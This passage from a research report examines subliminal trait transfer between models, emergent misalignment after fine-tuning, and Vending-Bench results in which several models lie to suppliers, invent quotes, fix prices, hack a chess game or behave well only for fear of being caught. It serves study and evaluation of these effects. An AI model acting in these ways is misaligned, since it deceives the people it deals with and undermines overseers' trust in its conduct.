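However, Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia after training all the weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) also reports the effect in models that had seemed immune, for example after training only the layer that represents input tokens. Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong, but it is fragile. A model such as Ministral may resist one training method and not another.

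### Skills, triggers and cheating

Later work tested traits that matter more than a preference for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to counting or spelling. A student model trained on those answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%. A student trained on answers from the same teacher model without the counting training scored 26.6%. Training only the attention layers of both teacher and student raised the result to 59.8%.

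Another teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on numbers, but replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. In the test most like behaviour at work, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by hacking. The student tried to hack in 58.3% of games, while the starting model tried in 10.9%.

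In the French and chess tests, the students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which hold far more information than the text. A developer who buys or downloads finished text doesn't have those probabilities. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used two methods based on subliminal learning to build datasets of ordinary-looking text. They found that these worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviour. No one has tested whether a habit of promising later work can spread this way.

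### When the student writes and another model scores

A student can pick up another model's traits even when it writes its own training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next token. Tang and colleagues removed text that mentioned the target animal, yet students still picked up the teacher's preference for it. This transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student shared a starting model. Much of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names that never appeared in the text, and excluding those names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

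A model can pick up a trait from another model that only scores its replies. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own replies, each scored once by an LLM judge with a hidden trait, picked up that trait. The trait didn't transfer when the researchers removed the difference between that judge's scores and those of other judges. A dataset's provenance therefore includes whatever scored or selected the replies, as well as whatever wrote them.

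### What a reader of the data can see

Some of what a writer passes on to a model is visible in the text. A reader can see the promises, the lower case and the writers' habit of agreeing first in a Slack log, and a search for "OpenAI" will find another assistant's name. People may still misjudge what a model will learn from text they can read. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict a behaviour that a dataset would cause, and the researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

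Inspecting a set of numbers does not reveal a preference hidden in it. Hadley and Gultepe report that the original team tried LLM judges and other methods on the data, and none could identify the trait. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell numbers written by a model that prefers pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

The trait does leave a trace that the right model can detect. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that made the starting model best at predicting the numbers. In theory this is the prompt the teacher had, because no other prompt fits the data as well. In 18 of 20 attempts, their method produced a prompt that named the right animal, while seven other search methods never did. It also worked on some datasets that hadn't changed the student at all, so a dataset can carry a trait without every student picking it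 up.

Filtering the text is a poor defence, since these datasets have already been filtered. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) penalises the student model for drifting from the starting model early in training, which greatly reduced the transfer of traits in its main experiments. But a version of the same penalty lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49% in Kitkana and Arora's digit-reading networks. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports another method that finds and blocks the traits without harming performance on the intended task.

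Messages that people typed don't come from a network that shares weights with the student, so the theorem gives no reason to expect hidden transfer from them. That changes if a developer has a model clean up, reword or score them, particularly if that model is a copy of the student. The developer would then need a control, such as a second student trained on the same messages reworded by the same model under a neutral system prompt. Someone who receives only the finished text can't run that comparison unless the supplier discloses the rewording model and its prompt.

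## How far can effects spread beyond the subject of the data?

Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's answers on subjects the dataset never mentions. In emergent misalignment, the best-known case, a model trained on a narrow subject such as insecure code then gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The bad behaviour is visible in the training data, unlike an owl preference hidden in lists of numbers, but few people would guess where else it appears. The effect is clear in some large models, weaker in many smaller ones, and depends on how the data is worded. Researchers disagree about its cause, and their explanations lead to different predictions for a model trained on office messages.

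### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model praised dictators and recommended crimes, according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

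An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled text. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how far the effect spreads, because the team couldn't choose those questions based on the results.

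In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, but models trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first.

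The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch by skimming the data. Datasets that were only partly wrong also caused misalignment. With the size held at 6,000 examples, it appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code examples were bad.

Wang and colleagues got the same effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. The model received only a score and had no wrong answers to imitate, so the spread can't depend entirely on copying another model's text.

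Models trained to cheat on coding tasks gave no misaligned answers in the main test. But they gave confident answers to questions that required a tool they didn't have more often than models that hadn't learned to cheat. A test for malice alone would have missed this effect of the training.

### The same code, requested for a class

In a control that has shaped most later thinking about the effect, Betley's group kept the insecure code but changed the user's message to ask for vulnerable code for teaching a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared.

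The result suggests that the apparent intent behind a reply affects what a model learns from it. A model that had only learned to reproduce the code should have changed equally in both cases, but the code implies something different about its writer in each. A programmer who slips a security hole into a customer's software is careless or malicious, while one who writes the same lines at a teacher's request is being helpful.

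The teaching version may prevent misalignment for a reason unrelated to intent. Its requests for insecure code also give the model a cue for when to write it, and the test questions contain no such cue. A model could therefore pass the test by learning to behave badly only after that kind of request. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add an equally distinctive phrase that doesn't justify the insecure code, such as "this is for Tuesday's release". If intent explains the result, that version should still cause misalignment.

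Nadaf tested the control on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B, with mixed results. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than identical code framed as teaching material, a small difference in the expected direction. After training, though, the models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. The teaching request no longer reduced misaligned answers and may have increased them. The control is good evidence about GPT-4o, but developers can't assume that the same result holds for every model.

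### Old names for birds

The same group later found that harmless data can have an equally odd effect, which they called weird generalization. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, in which a user asks for the name of a bird and the assistant gives one of 208 American names that appear in John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) but have since gone out of use. After fine-tuning on this dataset, GPT-4.1 adopted a broad 19th-century persona. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38.

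The model's answer of 38 US states was correct from 1876 to 1889. The book dates from 1838, when there were 26, so the model hadn't inferred its exact date. It seems to have learned only the rough period. The dataset contains no history and nothing harmful, so the change is hard to explain as damage to the model's safety training.

Betley's group found a much weaker effect in open models, and so did Clarke and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b on 600 examples with outdated names and then asked them ten general questions. Qwen answered in a 19th-century persona 8.1% of the time, and neither model exceeded 10%, even though the questions began with the same user's name as the training requests. With 5,000 examples, all using outdated names, the rate was no higher than 4.9%.

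The effects also vary from one training run to the next. Ye and colleagues built 6,575 datasets with surprising side effects and found that some did not produce the effect again on retraining. Betley's group had observed the same with its own datasets. A single striking run is therefore weak evidence of what a dataset will usually do.

### Three explanations

Ye and colleagues list three explanations for such side effects. They overlap, but they differ on where a side effect should appear.

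| Explanation | Why the effect spreads | Where it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | The model shifts towards the kind of author who would write the data | Wherever that author would act differently, whatever the subject |
| Ordinary learning | A lesson carries over to prompts that resemble the training prompts | Mostly close to the training data |
| Geometry | Training moves the model along internal directions that several behaviours share | Wherever those directions matter, even if no reader could see a connection |

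### What kind of author would write this?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of the persona account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to write like many different people and characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply to that request.

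Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows how this could account for the teaching control. If $c$ is a kind of author, $x$ the request and $y$ the reply, then

$$p(c \mid x, y) \propto p(c)\,p(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a model starts with 95% of its weight on careful programmers and 5% on malicious ones. Careful programmers would answer an ordinary request with insecure code 1% of the time, and malicious ones 50% of the time. A single example of such an answer then raises the weight on malicious programmers to $0.025/(0.025+0.0095)$, or about 72%. If the user instead asks for insecure code for a class, both kinds of programmer would supply it, say, 90% of the time, so the weight stays at 5%.

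Training doesn't follow this formula literally. After 6,000 examples, the formula would leave almost no weight on careful authors, but the GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the wider set of questions.

The best evidence for the account comes from comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice. Wang and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was one they call the "toxic persona", which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other important features responded to sarcasm, which may mean that the model represented bad advice as a joke.

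*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the claim that models learn such characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning only brings them out.

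Nadaf tried to block this spread. He had a model read the same replies twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Removing that difference throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random one of the same size had no effect. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may be why the misalignment did not spread.

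Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment that imitation of replies can't explain. Researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

The account has weak points. A programmer who hides flaws in code would probably not announce a wish to rule the world, so the models resemble a cartoon villain more than a realistic saboteur. The features that Wang and colleagues found are consistent with such a villain, but nobody could have predicted that character from the code alone. Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that no plausible character would show, such as a model that says 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then that it is correct. They attribute this to the model playing its character badly. They may be right, but the account becomes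 hard to refute if any behaviour that doesn't fit the character can be explained this way. They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account covers.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) raises the related problem that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code also damages a model's ability to maintain any persona. Its evidence is that repeated answers to the same question varied more after fine-tuning, even under one persona. If so, some of the behaviour that looks like a new persona comes from the model's reduced ability to maintain one.

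### Ordinary learning from the data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that a simpler explanation is enough. They ran 822 prompts from real users through each starting model and measured how far the internal activity for each prompt was from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, the models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to that average. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset.

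The correlation is impressive because the distances come from the model before fine-tuning. But it uses scores averaged over groups of up to 20 similar prompts and is reported for the layer where it was strongest, and both choices make the link look tighter than it is for a single prompt. For the three advice datasets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code data didn't have this problem.

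Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. On average, models trained on the code versions gave misaligned answers 52.5% less often. The simplest persona account doesn't predict this difference, because a person who gives dangerous medical advice is just as dangerous when they write it as code.

They also compared the fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. Harm fell with distance in the fine-tuned models (an average correlation of −0.75) but not in the instructed models (−0.08). They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona. However, the correlations for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in the model at −0.66, the instruction and the fine-tuning produced almost the same pattern. The comparison is evidence against a persona that is equally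 active everywhere, which Marks and colleagues don't need to claim.

How strongly a behaviour spreads can be regular enough to predict. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and tested them on others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another subject, the results lay close to

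$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each pair of subjects. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so for about 31% of questions on the other subject. At 84%, the second figure would be about 62%.

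The same line fitted different models, training lengths and learning rates. So training for less time or at a lower learning rate reduces the side effect mainly because the model learns less of what the data teaches. The predictions were less reliable for models left out when the team fitted the line. A typical fit explained 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% in sycophantic ones.

Sycophancy spread to other subjects at almost full strength. A model trained to flatter people who asked legal questions was about as sycophantic on finance, security and sport. But the tendency to give unsafe advice was usually weaker on new subjects.

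Even good behaviour can spread to settings where it is wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but the test used settings where the same behaviour was inappropriate. On gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. On privacy, it rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Ordinary learning explains this without any change of character, because the model has learned the behaviour without learning which settings it suits.

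If similarity to the training data matters so much, superficial features could also distort the experiments. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to such features. Their results give particular reason to doubt quick cures. Wang and colleagues had reported that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code. Rao and colleagues also saw rapid recovery at first, but most of it disappeared once they controlled for differences in reply length.

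### Shared directions inside the model

On the geometric account, a dataset matters for the direction in which it pushes the model's internal activity, whatever the text appears to be about. The steering vectors that Blank and colleagues found behind subliminal learning are one example. Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues have turned the idea into a way of choosing data, which Ye and colleagues describe. For each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ in an ordinary dataset, they measure

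$$\log p(y \mid s, x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $s$ is a system prompt that gives the model some trait. They keep the replies whose probability the system prompt raises most. No single reply needs to show the trait, but thousands of slight leanings in the same direction can add up. When Ye and colleagues applied the method to eight behaviours, it raised only four of them, though its inventors had designed it for a different kind of training data.

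Several internal directions probably cause emergent misalignment, and datasets in a similar format tend to share one. Nadaf found strong agreement, 0.90 on a scale where chance gives 0.11, between models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Li and colleagues also found agreement between advice datasets, such as 0.77 between medical and financial advice in one model, but it was −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%. If the two datasets shared a direction, removing it should have lowered the rate.

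Mukherjee and colleagues provide separate evidence that a model's internals affect how far the effects of training spread. They trained some models only in their first three layers and others only in their last three, using the same unsafe medical advice. For home-repair questions, the slope $\beta$ was 0.63 when the first layers were trained and 0.37 when the last layers were trained, so the effects spread less with late-layer training. The content of the data alone can't explain that difference. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

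These results don't favour a single explanation. Similarity to the training data best predicts which prompts will draw bad answers, but the persona account best explains the bird-name result, because prompts about the number of US states look nothing like prompts about birds. The geometric account could describe how either process works inside the network.

### A hurried employee's messages

Most of these experiments used deliberately incorrect synthetic data. Ordinary human-written text seems to have less effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on faulty code from public repositories and on incorrect human answers to mathematics questions. Some models gave misaligned replies but also became incoherent. When the team excluded incoherent models, the rate of misaligned replies was below 1% for every dataset. The toxic persona feature was mostly inactive. Correct human answers had nearly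 the same effect as incorrect ones, which suggests that unfamiliar text disrupts the model generally.

On this evidence, training on an office archive is unlikely to make a model hostile. But Wang and colleagues tested for malice, and office messages are more likely to have milder side effects.

Nobody has tested the three explanations on workplace messages, so their predictions here are inference. Suppose a developer trains a model on messages from Tom, who is always in a hurry, agrees to everything and promises it for tomorrow. Such messages most likely come from a busy human employee, so the persona account predicts that the model will take on other traits of such a person, including ones Tom's messages never show. The model might give short answers about astronomy, say that its afternoon is full, or mention having just got back from lunch.

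Assistants sometimes claim to have a human body or possessions even without training on office data. Marks and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. They attribute such claims to the many human characters a model learns in pretraining. If they are right, training on one real employee's messages should make such claims more common.

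Gaps in the archive could matter too. A chat log that holds Tom's promises but not the files he emailed would look like the record of someone who doesn't keep his word. The persona account predicts that a model trained on this log would become less reliable in other ways, even if Tom delivered everything on time.

The wording of the system message should also matter. If the system message in every training example tells the model that it is Tom, the examples are evidence more about Tom than about the assistant in general, so the habit should weaken when that line is absent. Developers use the same reasoning in inoculation prompting, where they ask for the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training. The system message for Lazerowitz's Slack model said it was Ross, so on this account the model should defer less often without that message.

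If fine-tuning works like ordinary learning, its effects should spread less. The model should put off requests that resemble the ones Tom received, such as a casual message asking for a report, but answer a carefully worded geometry problem as it did before. How far the effect spreads may depend on the habit. If agreeing before asking spreads like sycophancy, it could appear in other subjects at almost full strength. It could also appear with the wrong people, since a quick yes that suits a colleague may mislead a customer.

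To predict effects using the geometric account, a developer would have to measure the directions in which the messages push the model, because reading the messages is not enough.

Three sets of test prompts would help to distinguish the explanations: office requests, tasks unrelated to the office, and personal questions such as "What did you do this morning?" If promises increased only in response to office requests, that would favour ordinary learning. If the model also began to describe its commute, and the training messages never mentioned one, that would favour the persona account.

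## Can training in business conduct make a model less honest?

Researchers deliberately produced most of the side effects described so far, but Anthropic found an unplanned one in a released model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model had been trained in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents, such as a supplier's AI that tries to cheat it. In the system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, so the company removed it. Opus 4.8 behaved better in a simulated business but earned much less. This is good evidence that business training can make a model less honest, but it doesn't show by how much, or that a model has to lie to do well in business.

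### A year of running a vending machine

The simulated business comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave when they work for long periods without supervision. In the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

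The original version mainly tested whether a model could keep track of a long task. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that every model had some runs that went off course, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. The second version adds suppliers who quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and unhappy customers who demand refunds. In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

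The system prompt tells the model that only its final bank balance counts. A lie that gets a lower price therefore raises the score, and the scoring has no penalty for lying. Andon Labs looks at a model's emails, notes and written reasoning to find out whether it lied.

Even the best models earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times the highest average balance a model had reached by September 2026.

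### Better conduct and lower earnings

Anthropic gives each model's final balance at two effort settings.

| Model | Max effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 also fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs found none of the earlier models' deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in it.

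But Opus 4.8 was much easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It was also a weaker negotiator, accepting supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 got.

Anthropic blames the lower earnings on these two weaknesses, which fits the removal of training in business and in dealing with adversaries. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. In the arena, it set its Coke price well above its competitors' prices and refused to lower it even when sales stopped.

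Opus 4.8 earned $7,945 less than Opus 4.7 at the Max effort setting but only $2,184 less at High. At Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at High. Andon Labs suspects that this filled the model's limited context faster, so the software had to condense its history more often and the model forgot more. The earnings gap at Max therefore probably reflects memory problems as well as honesty.

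Opus 4.8's better conduct may also have had little to do with ethics. In one run, it considered whether collusion would get it reported, decided that the rules allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. In another case, it refused to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on grounds of ethics and integrity. A model that avoids misconduct only to avoid punishment may misbehave when it thinks nobody is checking.

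### What Anthropic has and hasn't disclosed

Anthropic explains the cause in only a few sentences. It doesn't describe the tasks, how it rewarded the model on them or the size of the effect. Anthropic also hasn't published an ablation, an experiment that compares two copies of a model, one trained with a certain part of the training and one without it. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 can't replace that experiment, because the two models differ in other ways too. For example, Opus 4.8 does better on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests.

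Still, Anthropic investigates how its training environments affect alignment, so it may have internal evidence for the link. It also had little to gain from blaming its own training, and it gave up a commercially useful skill by removing that training.

Business training may not be the only source of such behaviour. Inc., a business newsletter, reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, told a supplier that other distributors were quoting $0.50 to $0.80 per unit for chips. Andon Labs says the model made these quotes up. Anthropic hasn't said whether Opus 4.6 had business training. If it didn't, something else must have caused the behaviour. Anthropic's claim that the training "contributed" to dishonesty in Opus 4.7 also allows for other causes.

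It is also unclear how far the dishonesty spread beyond business. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 about flawed code and in tests where tools were unavailable, neither of which involves bargaining. If removing the business training caused those improvements, the training had a broad side effect, as in emergent misalignment. But another change between the two models could have caused them.

Anthropic removed the training in business skills and the training against adversarial agents together, so we can't tell which one caused the dishonesty. We could find out by training four copies of a model, one with neither kind of training, one with both, and one with each kind alone. If only the business-skills training caused the dishonesty, Anthropic could keep the other kind and produce a model that resists scams without lying.

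Opus 4.8 also became more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or other text it reads. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, suggests that removing the training was the likely cause. This is plausible conjecture, since hidden instructions are one way to manipulate a model. But Anthropic doesn't make the connection, and a model can learn to doubt a supplier's offer without learning to ignore commands in a web page. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the difference between the two models largely disappeared.

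### How a reward for profit can teach lying

Anthropic mentions the removed training while discussing training environments, which suggests reinforcement learning, although a later description of it as a "business skill dataset" suggests a fixed collection of examples to imitate. If it was reinforcement learning, the model could have discovered deception without any examples to copy.

Suppose a model buys 100 cans of drink and sells them for $2 each. If it bargains honestly, it pays $1 a can and makes $100. If it invents a lower quote from another supplier, it pays $0.80 and makes $120. Suppose also that a supplier who catches the lie refuses to sell, which happens with probability $c$. Lying then earns more on average when

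$$120(1-c) > 100$$

which is true when $c$ is below one in six. A simulated supplier that can't check other suppliers' prices will rarely catch the lie, so a reward based only on profit favours lying.

Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, gained from a lie in a similar way during Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which the model was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It had asked for a discount to $1.00 and been refused, but it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched that price. If a training environment worked like this and rewarded only profit, the lie would have earned a higher reward than the truth. Anthropic hasn't said that its own environments worked this way.

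One remedy is to have a grader read the emails and penalise each lie it finds. In the example, if suppliers never catch the lie but the grader catches half of all lies, the penalty must exceed $40 per detected lie for honesty to earn more than lying. The model could still learn to tell lies that the grader misses.

### Deception returns

When Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May, it said it was working on training that would improve a model's business ability while keeping its behaviour ethical. Andon Labs' tests of later models suggest this has been difficult, though Anthropic hasn't said which of them, if any, received the new training.

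Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In other business simulations, it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to collude. However, Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and even allowing for that, it coordinated with them at more than twice the rate.

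Fable 5 also recognised that its conduct was wrong. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Andon Labs argues that models misbehave when their training rewards it but find ways to avoid thinking of themselves as bad. Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it would do. Training that penalises only obvious lies could produce that pattern, but the tests don't show how Anthropic trained the model.

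A model can become less honest without becoming good at business. Deception returned in Fable 5, but the model earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort setting and finished behind Opus 4.8 in the arena.

Claude Opus 5 recovered the lost earnings in July, with an average balance of $11,182. It effectively tied with Opus 4.7, since the $245 difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either average. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids to reach that balance. It also proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games.

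*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes one of these arrangements. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but promised not to report it to the simulated head office, then matched the lower price. Sol then asked head office to punish Opus 5. Head office acknowledged every report but never stepped in.

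Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Vending Times (2026). Many of these agreements may have been illegal price-fixing deals, and breaking a promise to fix prices could help customers. The count is a poor measure of honesty unless it separates such deals from ordinary sales contracts.

A week before that article appeared, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) described Opus 5 as Anthropic's most aligned model. Both descriptions could be accurate, because alignment tests cover many situations, and a model can do well in most of them yet lie when its instructions make profit the only goal.

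### Can a model be both honest and good at business?

Andon Labs' September tests used a strict definition of lying, because models often misremember prices. A false statement counted as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up on purpose. The table gives average balances in the solo version of the benchmark, with Opus 4.8 on the Max setting.

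| Model | Average balance | Deception | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | None found | Yes, less often |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | In all six arena games |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | None |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies | Not reported |

GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, which is strong evidence that a model can do well on this benchmark without lying. Honest models can still find cheaper suppliers, keep the machine full and set sensible prices. The result doesn't show how Anthropic could train such a model. GPT-6 Sol, also from OpenAI, lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for.

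Different kinds of misconduct can change separately. Opus 5.5, for example, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. Training a model only against price-fixing, or testing it only for that, would therefore miss much of the misconduct.

Newer models may also recognise the benchmark, which makes the results harder to interpret. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in Andon Labs' test. The model recognised that it was being tested and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low ranking may therefore be due more to suspicion than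 to honesty, and a model that takes its suppliers to be fake might treat real ones differently.

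## What workplace records are AI developers buying, and how are they used?

AI developers are buying the internal emails, chats, documents and code of companies that have closed or changed hands. In November 2026 a court approved Google's $10 million purchase of such records from the bankrupt airline Spirit. A developer can train a model to imitate what the employees wrote, or use the records to build a simulated workplace where a model practises tasks and a grader scores the results. Imitation is likely to pass on the employees' tone, norms and promises. In a simulated workplace, what the model learns depends mainly on what the grader rewards. Google hasn't said which method it plans to use.

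### The Spirit Airlines archive

Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026 and sold its remaining assets through a bankruptcy court in New York. Google opened the bidding for Spirit's internal data at $5 million, according to TechSpot's *Google pays $10 million for 100 million Spirit Airlines emails* (2026). It raised its offer to $10 million after Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data, bid $7.5 million. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, according to Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026).

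The archive may be much larger than the first court documents suggested. The blog post *Your Commits Are for Sale* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives higher figures from a November filing.

| | August estimate | November filing |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 100 million | 1.9 billion |
| Teams messages | 500 million | 664 million |
| SharePoint and OneDrive files | More than 37 million | 91 million |
| Lines of code | 30 million | 30 million |

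Duplicates may explain part of the nineteenfold rise in emails, because a mail system can store a separate copy of a message for each recipient. They would also affect training, since every token counts equally towards the loss. If Spirit sent an announcement to 5,000 employees and Google trained a model on every copy, the announcement would count as much as 5,000 different messages of the same length. The model would learn more about how managers write announcements than about how colleagues talk to each other. Developers can avoid this by removing duplicates.

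The sale also covers crew schedules, fuel slips, pricing models and IT support tickets. Airways Magazine points out that the package connects conversations with operational records. A developer could therefore match a planner's message agreeing to find a replacement crew with the schedule that shows whether the planner did. The Slack log that Lazerowitz used contained his promises but no record of the work that followed them.

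### Sales by smaller companies

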